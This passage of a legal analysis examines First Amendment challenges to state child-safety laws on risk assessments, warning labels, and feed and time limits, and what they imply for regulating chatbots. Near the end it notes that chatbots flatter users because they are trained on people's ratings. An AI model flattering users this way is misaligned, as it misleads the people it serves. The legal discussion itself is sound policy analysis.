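Access laws limit who may use a service, while other child-safety laws require companies to report to the state on the risks their products pose to children or to show users a warning. These requirements are the most relevant to the prediction that legislators will use the tools of child-safety law in general AI law. Companies have challenged both kinds of requirement as compelled speech and have won most of the early rulings.

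### Compelled speech and the exception for facts

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die," on his license plate. A law that makes people deliver a message dictates the content of their speech, so courts usually apply strict scrutiny.

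Applying strict scrutiny to every required disclosure would threaten laws that require ingredient lists and loan terms. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio disciplined Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, for advertising that clients injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the discipline for that omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services. Ohio only had to show that the disclosure was reasonably related to preventing deception and was not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since applied the same lenient test to disclosures that serve other aims, such as public health.

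*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the exception's limits. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was true, but the exception did not cover it because it described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and the Court did not consider abortion an uncontroversial topic. California could also have advertised its services itself. A second notice, for unlicensed centers, said only that they had no medical license. The Court blocked that one too, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and would have required the statement in as many as 13 languages on some advertisements. States defending warning labels can still cite the majority's statement that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

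### The Design Code's risk assessments

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It applies to businesses whose online products people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering a new product, a business had to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment answering eight questions. Four were about what children might encounter, such as harmful content, contacts or conduct. The other four were about the product's algorithms, targeted advertising, features that prolong use, and collection of sensitive personal information. The business then had to plan how to reduce each risk before children got access, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. Violations of the Act could cost up to $2,500 per child, or $7,500 if intentional.

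NetChoice sued in December 2022. In September 2023, Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act. She assumed that the milder test for commercial speech applied and found that every provision NetChoice had challenged would probably fail it. In August 2024, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the injunction against the assessments and the provisions tied to them. It lifted the rest of the injunction because Freeman had not weighed the full range of the other provisions' applications, as the Supreme Court had required in *Moody* while the appeal was pending.

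The panel's opinion, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Judge Milan Smith, 2024), treats the assessment as speech partly because a company had to form and express an opinion about harm to children. California argued that the reports were confidential and incidental to its regulation of data. Smith answered that producing the reports was the provision's main effect, and that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government reads what a company is required to write.

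The second reason is that the assessment made companies act as censors for the state. California argued that a company could manage the risks of its data practices without judging content. Smith tested this with the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The company must decide which material about eating disorders is harmful before it can tell whether that is a risk, and it must decide what to block to reduce the risk.

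Smith applied strict scrutiny because the opinions California required had nothing to do with a commercial transaction. *Zauderer* did not apply, since the reports had to include judgments and not just facts. The requirement failed that test because California could instead have promoted content filters, educated families about them and enforced existing criminal laws.

The ruling also shows that reporting duties are unusually vulnerable to facial challenges, even after *Moody*. Every business covered by the Design Code had to answer the same questions about harmful content, so the court could judge the requirement for all of them at once.

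### Assessments of data and design

Eric Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that the decision would help defeat risk assessments in other privacy and AI laws. If he is right, many laws would be in doubt. According to the National Law Review, 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws then on the books required assessments for high-risk uses of data.

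The opinion supports a narrower reading. Smith wrote that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be unobjectionable, but that this duty was a problem because the risk was that children would see disfavored speech. He also suggested that California could have defined the relevant data practices and product designs without mentioning harmful content or a proxy for it.

An assessment limited to data practices or product functions would probably still count as speech, because Smith held that even the forced disclosure of purely commercial information triggers First Amendment review. But the requirement would have a good chance of facing a milder test and passing it. This is an inference from the opinion's reasoning. In 2026, the same panel considered a different provision that mentioned "data management practices" and left open whether the phrase, in its ordinary meaning, would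 trigger First Amendment review at all.

Questions about a chatbot's function might include how long it stores a teenager's conversations, whether its age detection works, and whether it sends messages unprompted. A company can answer these without judging what the chatbot says, but it would have to make that judgment if the state asked whether the chatbot might encourage an eating disorder. The state would defend that question as product testing, as Common Sense Media's comparison with car seats suggests. This defense would be stronger for a chatbot than for a social network, because a chatbot's words come from the product rather than from other users, but its strength depends on whether the First Amendment protects those words.

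### The rest of the Design Code

After the 2024 ruling, NetChoice asked Freeman for a new injunction on a broader theory, arguing that the Act's definition of a product "likely to be accessed by children" was content-based and that strict scrutiny therefore applied to every requirement that depended on it. Freeman agreed and blocked the whole Act again in March 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

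The same Ninth Circuit panel reversed most of that order a year later, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026). The definition in California's Act lists six signs that children are likely to use a product. One is design elements that appeal to children, such as cartoons, music and celebrities. This resembles the list that led two judges to call Ohio's Act content-based. But a product needs only one sign, and two of them depend on audience data alone, so a ride-hailing or ticketing app could fall under California's Act without anyone looking at its content. NetChoice had built no record about such businesses, so the panel held that its facial challenge would probably fail. The panel did not decide whether any of the signs was content-based.

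The panel also lifted the injunction against the age-estimation requirement. A business must estimate the ages of its young users or give every user the Act's privacy protections for children. The second option puts the adult version of the wedge claim into the statute, since a company that doesn't sort its users by age must treat them all as minors. Smith suggested that this option might reduce any burden on speech. A privacy default inconveniences adults very little, but the same choice in a chatbot law would be much harder to defend, because it could require a company to check everyone's age or give adults a chatbot that avoids adult subjects.

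The restrictions on how companies use children's data fared worse, and the panel kept them blocked as too vague, along with a ban on manipulative designs known as "dark patterns". The restrictions barred uses "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being and let companies justify some practices as being in the "best interests of children". California compared the second phrase to the standard family courts use. Smith replied that a family court applies the standard to one child, using a full record, whereas a website would have to apply it in advance to every child who might visit. He also thought a company could not know whether lost sleep or hurt feelings counted as material detriment. AI bills that impose broad duties to protect children's well-being risk the same vagueness objection.

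Each side could claim a victory. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions at issue as still blocked on its case page. The assessments remain blocked, but the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* that several other duties could take effect from April 2, 2026, including age estimation, high-privacy default settings and notices that children can understand. The panel sent the case back to Freeman. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed to delay enforcement during an earlier round of the case.

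### Reports on moderation and training data

Less than three weeks after its 2024 ruling on the Design Code, the same panel decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The case concerned AB 587, a California law that was not limited to children. It required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The companies also had to report how they enforced those terms. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

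The Ninth Circuit reversed. Smith, again writing for the panel, reasoned that a company could not complete the reports without taking a position on the intensely disputed question of what counts as hate speech or disinformation. The reports were also not commercial speech, because they proposed no transaction. The panel held that a law compelling this kind of speech must pass strict scrutiny even if it is a transparency measure, as California described AB 587, and that the law's reporting requirements probably could not. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those requirements.

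AB 2013, another California law, requires disclosures that are closer to plain fact. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to build them, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, including a Fifth Amendment claim that the law takes xAI's trade secrets.

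Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data disclosure law in early March 2026. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement but found its trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. The ruling is weaker support for transparency laws than the result suggests, because xAI could return with better evidence.

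xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and AB 2013 stays in force unless a court blocks it. In July 2026, Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, told the appeals court that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems. The institute argued in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit's answer will be the best available guide to how *Zauderer* applies to AI developers.

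### Published safety frameworks

Frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to publish a framework explaining how they test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and what they do about those risks. Such a framework is less purely factual than a list of datasets but less political than a definition of hate speech.

Much of what goes into a framework is factual. A developer can state which tests it runs, what results would make it delay a release and who makes that decision. It chooses its own procedures and describes them in its own words. The risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, are also mostly risks of physical harm rather than exposure to bad ideas. These features distinguish a framework from the Design Code's assessments and fit Smith's suggestion that a state may ask about other kinds of risk.

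*X Corp.* is the better precedent for a developer that wants to challenge a framework law. AB 587 also required companies to describe their own policies, and the Ninth Circuit still found that it compelled them to express opinions. A developer could argue that the danger of AI catastrophe is as disputed as the topics AB 587 covered, and that a safety framework is not commercial speech because it proposes no sale. That argument would be strongest against a law that required developers to estimate how likely their models were to cause a disaster, and weakest against one that required test results. A framework law would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge if it required developers to disclose procedures and measurements.

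The First Amendment analysis also depends on what the law requires a developer to do with its findings. Smith's second objection to the Design Code depended on the duty to reduce risks, which in practice meant blocking content. A frontier developer can tighten security around its model without blocking anything people read, but training the model to refuse questions about pathogens limits what it will write, so a legal duty to do that would raise a separate speech question.

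This complicates the hope that child-safety laws could lead to audits and risk reports in general AI law. Harm to children online often comes from something they read or watch, so a child-safety assessment tends to cover content, and California's requirement failed because of its questions about content. A general AI law that covers weapons or cyberattacks may be easier to defend than the child-safety law that was meant to be its precedent. An AI bill that copied the Design Code's wording would have the same main weakness.

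### Warning labels on social media

Four states have passed warning-label laws for social media that NetChoice is challenging.

| State | What users must see | Who sees it, and when | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (HB 24-1136) | Information on how social media affects young people's health, or recurring pop-up notices | Users under 18; pop-ups after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. | Preliminary injunction, November 2025; appeal before the Tenth Circuit |
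| Minnesota (HF 2) | A state-written warning of "potential negative mental health impacts" | Every user, at every visit | Suit filed April 2026; state has moved to dismiss |
| California (AB 56) | The Surgeon General's warning about social media and young people | Users not known to be adults; on first use each day and again after three hours | Suit filed October 2026 |
| New York (S4505) | A state-written warning | Young users of addictive features, at first use and periodically | Suit filed November 2026 |

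California's label is the most specific. It cites the Surgeon General as saying that social media may benefit some young users but is associated with "significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe".

The only ruling so far in these four cases concerns Colorado's law. The law requires companies either to show minors research-based information about the effects of social media or to send them pop-ups when they have been on the service for a long time or are using it late at night. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports NetChoice, described this as a choice between promoting the state's preferred research and prodding young people to stop using the app.

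Colorado argued that companies could write the message themselves. NetChoice (2025) replied that the research does not cover every website, yet every website subject to the law would have to draw conclusions from it. It also doubted that companies would really be free to choose their own words, because the attorney general, who enforces the law, had already taken a public position on what the studies show, and a company that read them differently would be taking a risk.

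Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the law on November 6, 2025, in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. The state had defended it as a regulation of commercial speech. Martínez disagreed because the message advertises nothing, proposes no transaction and gives the platforms "no economic motivation" to convey it (quoted in AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*). He also thought the required information amounted to opinions on a question that researchers still debate, so *Zauderer* did not apply. Goldman's *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (2025) reports that NetChoice could challenge the law on its face and that the law failed strict scrutiny.

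Colorado appealed in December 2025, and at least 18 attorneys general backed it in May 2026. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the messages "fact-based notices" about products that many users find addictive. *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law* (Curley, 2026) reports their fallback argument that protecting minors' mental health would justify the law even under strict scrutiny. That argument will be difficult to sustain after *NIFLA*, since a state can run its own advertisements about social media without making the platforms speak.

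Minnesota's warning-label law directly affects adults. In its original complaint, NetChoice objected that the warning would appear to every user on every visit, including people who came to read the news or watch a religious service. The law was due to take effect on July 1, 2026. MPR News (2026) reported that the suicide-prevention group SAVE supports the law and condemned the suit as one fought with big technology companies' money and lawyers.

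Minnesota's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) relies heavily on a comparison with tobacco. Minnesota argues that social media companies, like cigarette makers, assured the public that their products were safe despite knowing better, then turned to the First Amendment when the state required a label. If the companies did mislead people, that would strengthen Minnesota's case, because the original purpose of *Zauderer* was to correct deception. But the comparison depends on social media being harmful, which the parties dispute. Nobody now seriously contests that smoking causes cancer, while the evidence on social media is mostly correlational. In its amended complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026), NetChoice called the subject a matter of "intense scholarly and social debate".

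Two Fifth Circuit decisions from March 2024 show how much this difference matters. The court upheld new federal cigarette warnings with graphic pictures as factual and uncontroversial, but it blocked health warnings that Texas's HB 1181 required on pornography sites. Those warnings stated, among other things, that pornography is "potentially biologically addictive," and the court found the science too contentious for *Zauderer*. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court later upheld the law's age checks and left the decision on the warnings in place.

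California's label has a better chance than Minnesota's on this point because it accurately reports what the Surgeon General said. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone sellers to tell customers about federal radiation guidelines because each sentence of the notice was literally true. But literal truth does not always suffice. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same court rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One version stated both that an international agency considered glyphosate a probable carcinogen and that American regulators disagreed, but the court thought this still gave one side of the debate too much weight.

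The glyphosate precedent makes California's task harder but does not decide the new case, because the evidence on social media is more evenly divided than the evidence on glyphosate, where most regulators rejected the warning's conclusion. NetChoice argues that California's label forces its members to act as a "mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. It makes a similar argument in New York, where it relies on the Colorado injunction, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A Tenth Circuit decision would therefore influence all four cases, though it would bind only the courts in its own region.

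### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Several chatbot laws require a simpler message. California's SB 243, for example, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. This disclosure is much easier to defend than a health warning because it is true of every chatbot and no researcher disputes it. It also prevents deception about the service itself, much as the disclosure in Zauderer did by telling clients what they might owe.

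A company could still argue, as NetChoice did successfully in Colorado, that the surrounding speech is not commercial, since a conversation with a chatbot is not an advertisement. But the notice identifies what the company is supplying, so a court would probably find the commercial connection stronger than in Colorado. The company could also argue that the notice appears too often. Under *NIFLA*, even a requirement to disclose a plain fact can be unduly burdensome, and a reminder after every message would ruin an interactive story. SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, which is probably not a heavy burden.

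Other messages required by the same law are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The three-hour reminder must also encourage the minor to take a break, which is advice rather than fact and resembles Colorado's pop-ups. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A state could defend that warning as cautious and obviously true, but a company could argue that it implies a danger researchers have not established. A court might therefore uphold the notice that a chatbot is an AI but block the suitability warning.

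The AI notice is also the easiest of these duties to extend to adults, because adults can mistake a chatbot for a person too. SB 243 already applies it to users of any age. That supports a modest version of the wedge claim, since the notice changes what the company must display but requires no change to the model.

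## Limits on feeds, notifications and time online

Several states have tried to limit personalized feeds, late-night notifications or time online for minors. Unlike warning labels, which only tell users about a product's risks, these laws are meant to change the product itself. They give states their best argument that a child-safety law need not regulate speech, and chatbots have features comparable to the ones they restrict.

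### Product features and editorial choices

The states argue that a feature like autoplay is part of how a service works, regardless of what it plays. A ban on autoplay for minors treats a sermon and a prank video alike, and a minor can still look up either one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has filed briefs supporting California, describes such features as "content-agnostic" in *NetChoice v. Bonta (CA Addictive Feeds Law)*. California's attorney general's office went further and said that its feed law "does not regulate speech", according to Courthouse News' *Tech lobbyists sue Calif. attorney general over law protecting kids*. If a court agreed, the state would need only a reasonable basis for the law. If the court instead thought that the law affected speech, but without regard to its content, it would apply intermediate scrutiny.

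Technology companies reply that choosing and arranging other people's words is expression, like an editor's layout of a front page. Meta argued in a 2025 complaint that California cannot dictate how the company arranges posts, just as it cannot dictate how a library arranges books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025).

The companies' main authority is *Moody*. Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for a fuller analysis, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained why Texas probably could not apply its law to feeds like Facebook's. Kagan relied on decisions such as *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked, and *Hurley* (1995), which let the organizers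 of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. A platform makes a similar choice when it removes hate speech under its own standards, and a state may not override that choice to get the mix of views it prefers.

In a footnote, Kagan left open the question of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without regard to independent standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a concurrence. The largest platforms' feeds remove posts that break the rules, then rank the rest by predicting what each user will like. Both sides can therefore cite *Moody*, and the California cases are largely about which part of that process the state has regulated.

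### SB 976 in the Ninth Circuit

California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, in 2024. It defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the person viewing them or that person's device. A feed made up only of posts from accounts the viewer follows is exempt. The Act also sets defaults, which parents can change, for minors' accounts. One default stops notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. and, on weekdays during the school year, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. (Fortune, 2024).

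NetChoice sued in November 2024. The next month, Edward Davila, a federal trial judge in San Jose, blocked two provisions, and California did not appeal. The Ninth Circuit reviewed most of the rest in September 2025 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, with an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson.

| Provision | What it requires | Rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | None for minors without a parent's consent | NetChoice's challenge failed in 2025; motions by Meta, TikTok and Google failed in August 2026 |
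| Time on that feed | One hour a day for minors, unless a parent changes it | Same as above |
| Notifications | None to minors at night or in school hours without a parent's permission | Davila blocked it in 2024 |
| Like counts | Hidden from minors in the feed, unless a parent agrees | The Ninth Circuit ordered it blocked in 2025 |
| Private accounts | Only a minor's connections can see or answer the minor's posts, unless a parent agrees | It passed intermediate scrutiny in 2025 |
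| Annual report | Companies disclose how many minors use the service and how many have parental consent | Davila blocked it in 2024 |
| Age assurance | From 2027, companies treat users as minors unless they have reasonably determined otherwise | The Ninth Circuit found it too early to decide in 2025 |

NetChoice lost on feeds, but the court did not settle whether feed algorithms are expressive. Nelson wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, while one that only reflects users' behavior back to them probably is not. A court would have to examine each company's algorithm to decide how expressive it is, so NetChoice could not bring an as-applied challenge for its members. Its facial challenge failed because it had not shown how the Act would affect the many other sites that might be covered, which Nelson suggested could include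 ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com.

The ruling on like counts is the most useful one for AI. Under SB 976's default settings, a platform could show a minor a post, and presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but not how many. Nelson called this restriction content-based because it depended on what the platform communicated, and applied strict scrutiny. The restriction failed because California could have encouraged platforms to offer optional filters instead. The private-account default fared better because it limits the audience for anything a minor posts, regardless of content. The panel accepted that minors without a worldwide audience would spend less time seeking its approval.

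The age-assurance provision directly affects adults. Through 2026, the Act's limits apply only to users a company knows are minors. From January 1, 2027, companies must apply them to everyone unless they have "reasonably determined" that a user is an adult, under regulations the attorney general must issue. Like California's Design Code, the Act could therefore extend a children's rule to adults, but the burden on them depends on how companies determine age. Davila found that some tools can estimate age in the background without asking users for anything, and most adults might never notice those.

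### The platforms' own suits

Meta, TikTok and Google each sued in November 2025 and supplied the details about their feeds that NetChoice had not. On August 5, 2026, Judge Davila refused to block the feed provisions, including the one-hour default (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

Davila divided making a feed into moderation and personalization. In moderation, a company removes or demotes posts that violate its community standards. People wrote those standards, which express judgments such as that hate speech is bad. In personalization, software predicts how each user will respond to the remaining posts. Meta's models estimate the probability that the user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combine the estimates into a ranking score. Of the two, SB 976 restricts only personalization.

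The companies said that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the companies infer what is interesting from the user's data rather than deciding it themselves. A user sees cat videos because of what the user has watched, regardless of the executives' opinions. He called the feed "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. The companies also said that their employees had designed the systems and chosen the goal of maximizing engagement, but Davila did not think choosing a goal turned the result into a message. Because he found no likely infringement of the First Amendment, California did not have to justify the law.

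Davila's distinction between the two processes is convincing. Texas tried to make platforms carry posts they wanted to remove, whereas SB 976 lets them remove whatever they like. The claim that ranking expresses nothing is less convincing. A YouTube executive told the court that its system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction", which suggests a judgment that some ways of holding people's attention are better than others. Magazine editors who use reader surveys to help choose stories are still exercising editorial judgment. Davila also took his description of feeds as "dumb pipes" from Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, not from Kagan's. An appeals court could find some expression in the ranking and still let California enforce the law under intermediate scrutiny, which would be a safer basis for the result.

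In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) called the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. A week after the ruling, the platforms tried again to block the law. Meta said the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026).

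### Virginia's daily limit

Virginia's SB 854 requires social media platforms to use commercially reasonable methods to identify users under 16 and to limit each of them to one hour a day per service, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in *NetChoice v. Jones*. A parent can raise the limit. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and Judge Patricia Giles blocked it on February 27.

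Virginia argued that a time limit is content-neutral because it applies whatever a teenager is watching. Giles looked instead at which services the law covered. It applied to sites that carry users' posts but not to those that select their own material, and she concluded that the legislature had drawn this line because it thought user-generated content was more harmful. MediaPost's *Virginia AG Fights To Restore Mandatory Social Media Time Limits* quotes her as saying the law should therefore "be treated as though it is content based". On this reasoning, the law is flawed because a teenager could spend all evening on a streaming service but only an hour watching documentaries on YouTube.

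Other courts may not accept that reasoning. The Ninth Circuit found SB 976 content-neutral as a whole, even though it also covers only posts that users create or share. In that case, however, NetChoice challenged other parts of the law's definition. Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit in March. In April, the court refused to suspend the injunction because the state had not first asked the trial court to do so, according to Law360's *4th Circuit Denies Stay Of Injunction Preventing Social Media Law Enforcement* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reports that a panel later voted 2–1 to keep the injunction during the appeal.

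Time limits have fared better when they cover less of a service and leave more to parents. Nebraska requires platforms to give parents a tool for limiting their children's time, and NetChoice did not challenge that requirement when it challenged other parts of the law in May 2026. Davila refused to block California's default limit, which covers only the personalized feed. Virginia's default, by contrast, would have shut teenagers out of the entire service after an hour, including messages from friends.

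### Arkansas's ban on encouraging compulsive use

Arkansas's Act 900 of 2025 regulated effects instead of particular features. It barred platforms from practices meant "to evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors (Grajeda, 2025, *Internet group files another federal suit over Arkansas social media laws*). NetChoice objected that nobody could tell what this prohibited. In its complaint, it asked how many times a day a user could check an account before the habit became compulsive.

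The objection is a good one because engineers can't find out in advance whether a feature will produce compulsive behavior, which depends partly on the teenager. SB 976 is easier to apply, since it turns on whether a feed uses someone's viewing history, and an engineer can check that in the company's own code. In the California case, NetChoice complained that "addictive feed" was vague. Nelson rejected the complaint because the Act defines the term without relying on the word "addictive", but he acknowledged that a law simply prohibiting addictive algorithms might be too vague.

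Act 900 also required platforms to stop sending minors notifications between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless their parents chose otherwise. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the Act in April 2026 because it probably violated the First Amendment, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas' *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he had already blocked Act 901, a companion law that made platforms liable for certain harmful effects on users. Among other objections, NetChoice had argued that Act 901 was vague.

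### California's 2026 feed law

Governor Newsom signed AB 1709 on September 10, 2026. The bill began as a complete ban on social media for children, but lawmakers narrowed it to product features, according to EPIC (2026). *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will take effect in January and covers features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. Platforms must remove these features for users under 16 or delete those users' accounts. The law also sets requirements for age assurance.

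Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits on November 4. They rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. According to Lecher, Meta argues that the law would make California "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Google emphasizes parental choice, which SB 976 had preserved by letting parents consent to a personalized feed. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* dismisses the suits as mostly repeating arguments that Davila rejected in August. But TikTok filed in a different federal district, so another judge may consider those arguments afresh.

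Google's claims suggest that autoplay is harder to defend as speech than a feed, since starting the next video automatically communicates very little. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) describes Google as invoking both the First Amendment and Section 230 against the limit on feeds, but only Section 230 against the limit on autoplay.

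AB 1709 may have a vagueness problem that SB 976 avoided. An April version of the bill, summarized in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), treated a feature as addictive if it was "psychologically exploitative", was meant to hold users' attention as much as possible, and could be expected to make their use compulsive. Bonk (2026), in *Google, Meta and TikTok are all suing California*, uses the same phrase for the law as enacted. The April version named examples, including autoplay and endless scrolling, which would give companies much more guidance than Arkansas did. But it also covered their "functional equivalent", and companies would have to guess what that includes.

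Meta had agreed to similar changes in August as part of $18 billion in settlements with states, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). The settlements do not defeat Meta's suit, because a company can agree by contract to limits that the First Amendment would not let a state impose. But they make it harder for Meta to argue that it cannot run its services with these changes.

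### What carries over to chatbots

Like Ohio's access law, most of these laws do not cover an ordinary chatbot. But a legislature could use the same methods to limit how long a minor talks to a chatbot, what the chatbot remembers, when it sends notifications and how much it flatters the minor.

Section 230 would probably be a weaker defense for a chatbot developer than for a social network, because a chatbot composes its own replies. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that if Section 230 doesn't cover material a platform adds itself, the First Amendment should protect that material as the platform's own expression, but notes that Davila's order casts doubt on this. How far the feed rulings apply to chatbots therefore depends on whether courts treat a chatbot's output as speech.

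A session limit looks like a product feature because it ends a conversation after a fixed time, whatever the subject. But Virginia's limit looked like one too. If a state limited time with companion chatbots but not with video games or streaming services, a judge who followed Giles's reasoning would ask why, and the state might have to answer that it thinks the conversations are more harmful. A timer that parents can set, like Nebraska's, would be much safer legally.

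A memory default might bar a chatbot from carrying information about a minor between conversations unless a parent agreed. It would apply equally to a teenager's favorite band and suicidal thoughts. Like SB 976's feed rule, it would restrict the use of personal data. The main difficulty is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records in their marketing. The platforms cited *Sorrell* against SB 976. Davila agreed that knowing one's audience can make an expressive message more compelling, but he thought the feeds had no message to improve. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, its developer could argue that memory makes them more persuasive and that *Sorrell* applies.

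A state can also limit the hours when notifications are sent without considering their content. But a notification is still a message from the company, and courts have blocked the limits in both California and Arkansas, so states can't assume that a notification rule will count as just a product rule. A law that banned only emotional appeals, such as a companion chatbot telling a teenager that it feels lonely, would be even harder to defend because it would depend on what the message said.

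A rule against flattery has that problem in every application, because nobody can tell whether a reply is flattery without reading it and deciding whether the praise is deserved. Calling a student's essay excellent may be flattery or an accurate assessment, depending on the essay. If a rule hiding like counts is content-based, a restriction on praise almost certainly is too, and a state would have to meet strict scrutiny if the reply is protected speech. The state would also have to define flattery precisely enough to avoid the vagueness objection that NetChoice raised in Arkansas.

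A state might do better to regulate how developers train chatbots. Chatbots flatter users partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. A law could forbid training a chatbot to maximize the time minors spend with it. This would regulate the system's goal rather than its words, and Davila did not consider the choice to maximize engagement expressive. But developers also train models to follow written standards about what to say, which resemble the community standards that *Moody* protects. Davila could separate moderation from personalization because the platforms perform them in different steps. A court would find that harder with a chatbot, because training combines the engagement goal and the written standards in a single model.

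Developers could meet limits on session length, memory and notifications by adding a mode for teenagers. Training a separate model for minors would cost far more, so many developers would probably apply a training rule to the model that adults and businesses use as well. A training rule would therefore give more support than those limits to the claim that child-safety law is a route to general AI regulation.

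## Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The parties in the social media cases agreed that posts are speech, because people wrote or filmed them. No human chose the words of a chatbot's reply, so a court may first have to decide whether the First Amendment protects the reply. If it does not, a state would need only a reasonable basis for a law forbidding chatbots to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm. The requirement in *Brown* to prove harm would not apply, nor would most rulings against content restrictions.

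Some of the First Amendment precedents would still apply even if chatbot output were not protected speech. Requiring a risk report or warning label compels the company itself to speak. A rule that shut a chatbot down after an hour would also stop the user from typing, and the user's own words are speech.

If a court held, in a suit about a fourteen-year-old, that a chatbot's output is not speech, legislatures could also regulate what chatbots tell adults. That ruling could open the way to general AI regulation even if no legislature copied a child-safety statute. Salib (2024), a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues for such a holding in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, for reasons unrelated to children. Salib thinks that laws against AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyberattacks must limit what models can output, and that the most effective of those laws would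 be hard to defend under strict scrutiny. In *AI + 1A*, written for TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) expects the same holding to let the government dictate what models must and must not say.

A ruling that output is speech would not make developers immune. The First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh points out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output would remain subject to established exceptions, such as the one for defamation. A content-neutral rule would also face only intermediate scrutiny.

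### The developer as speaker

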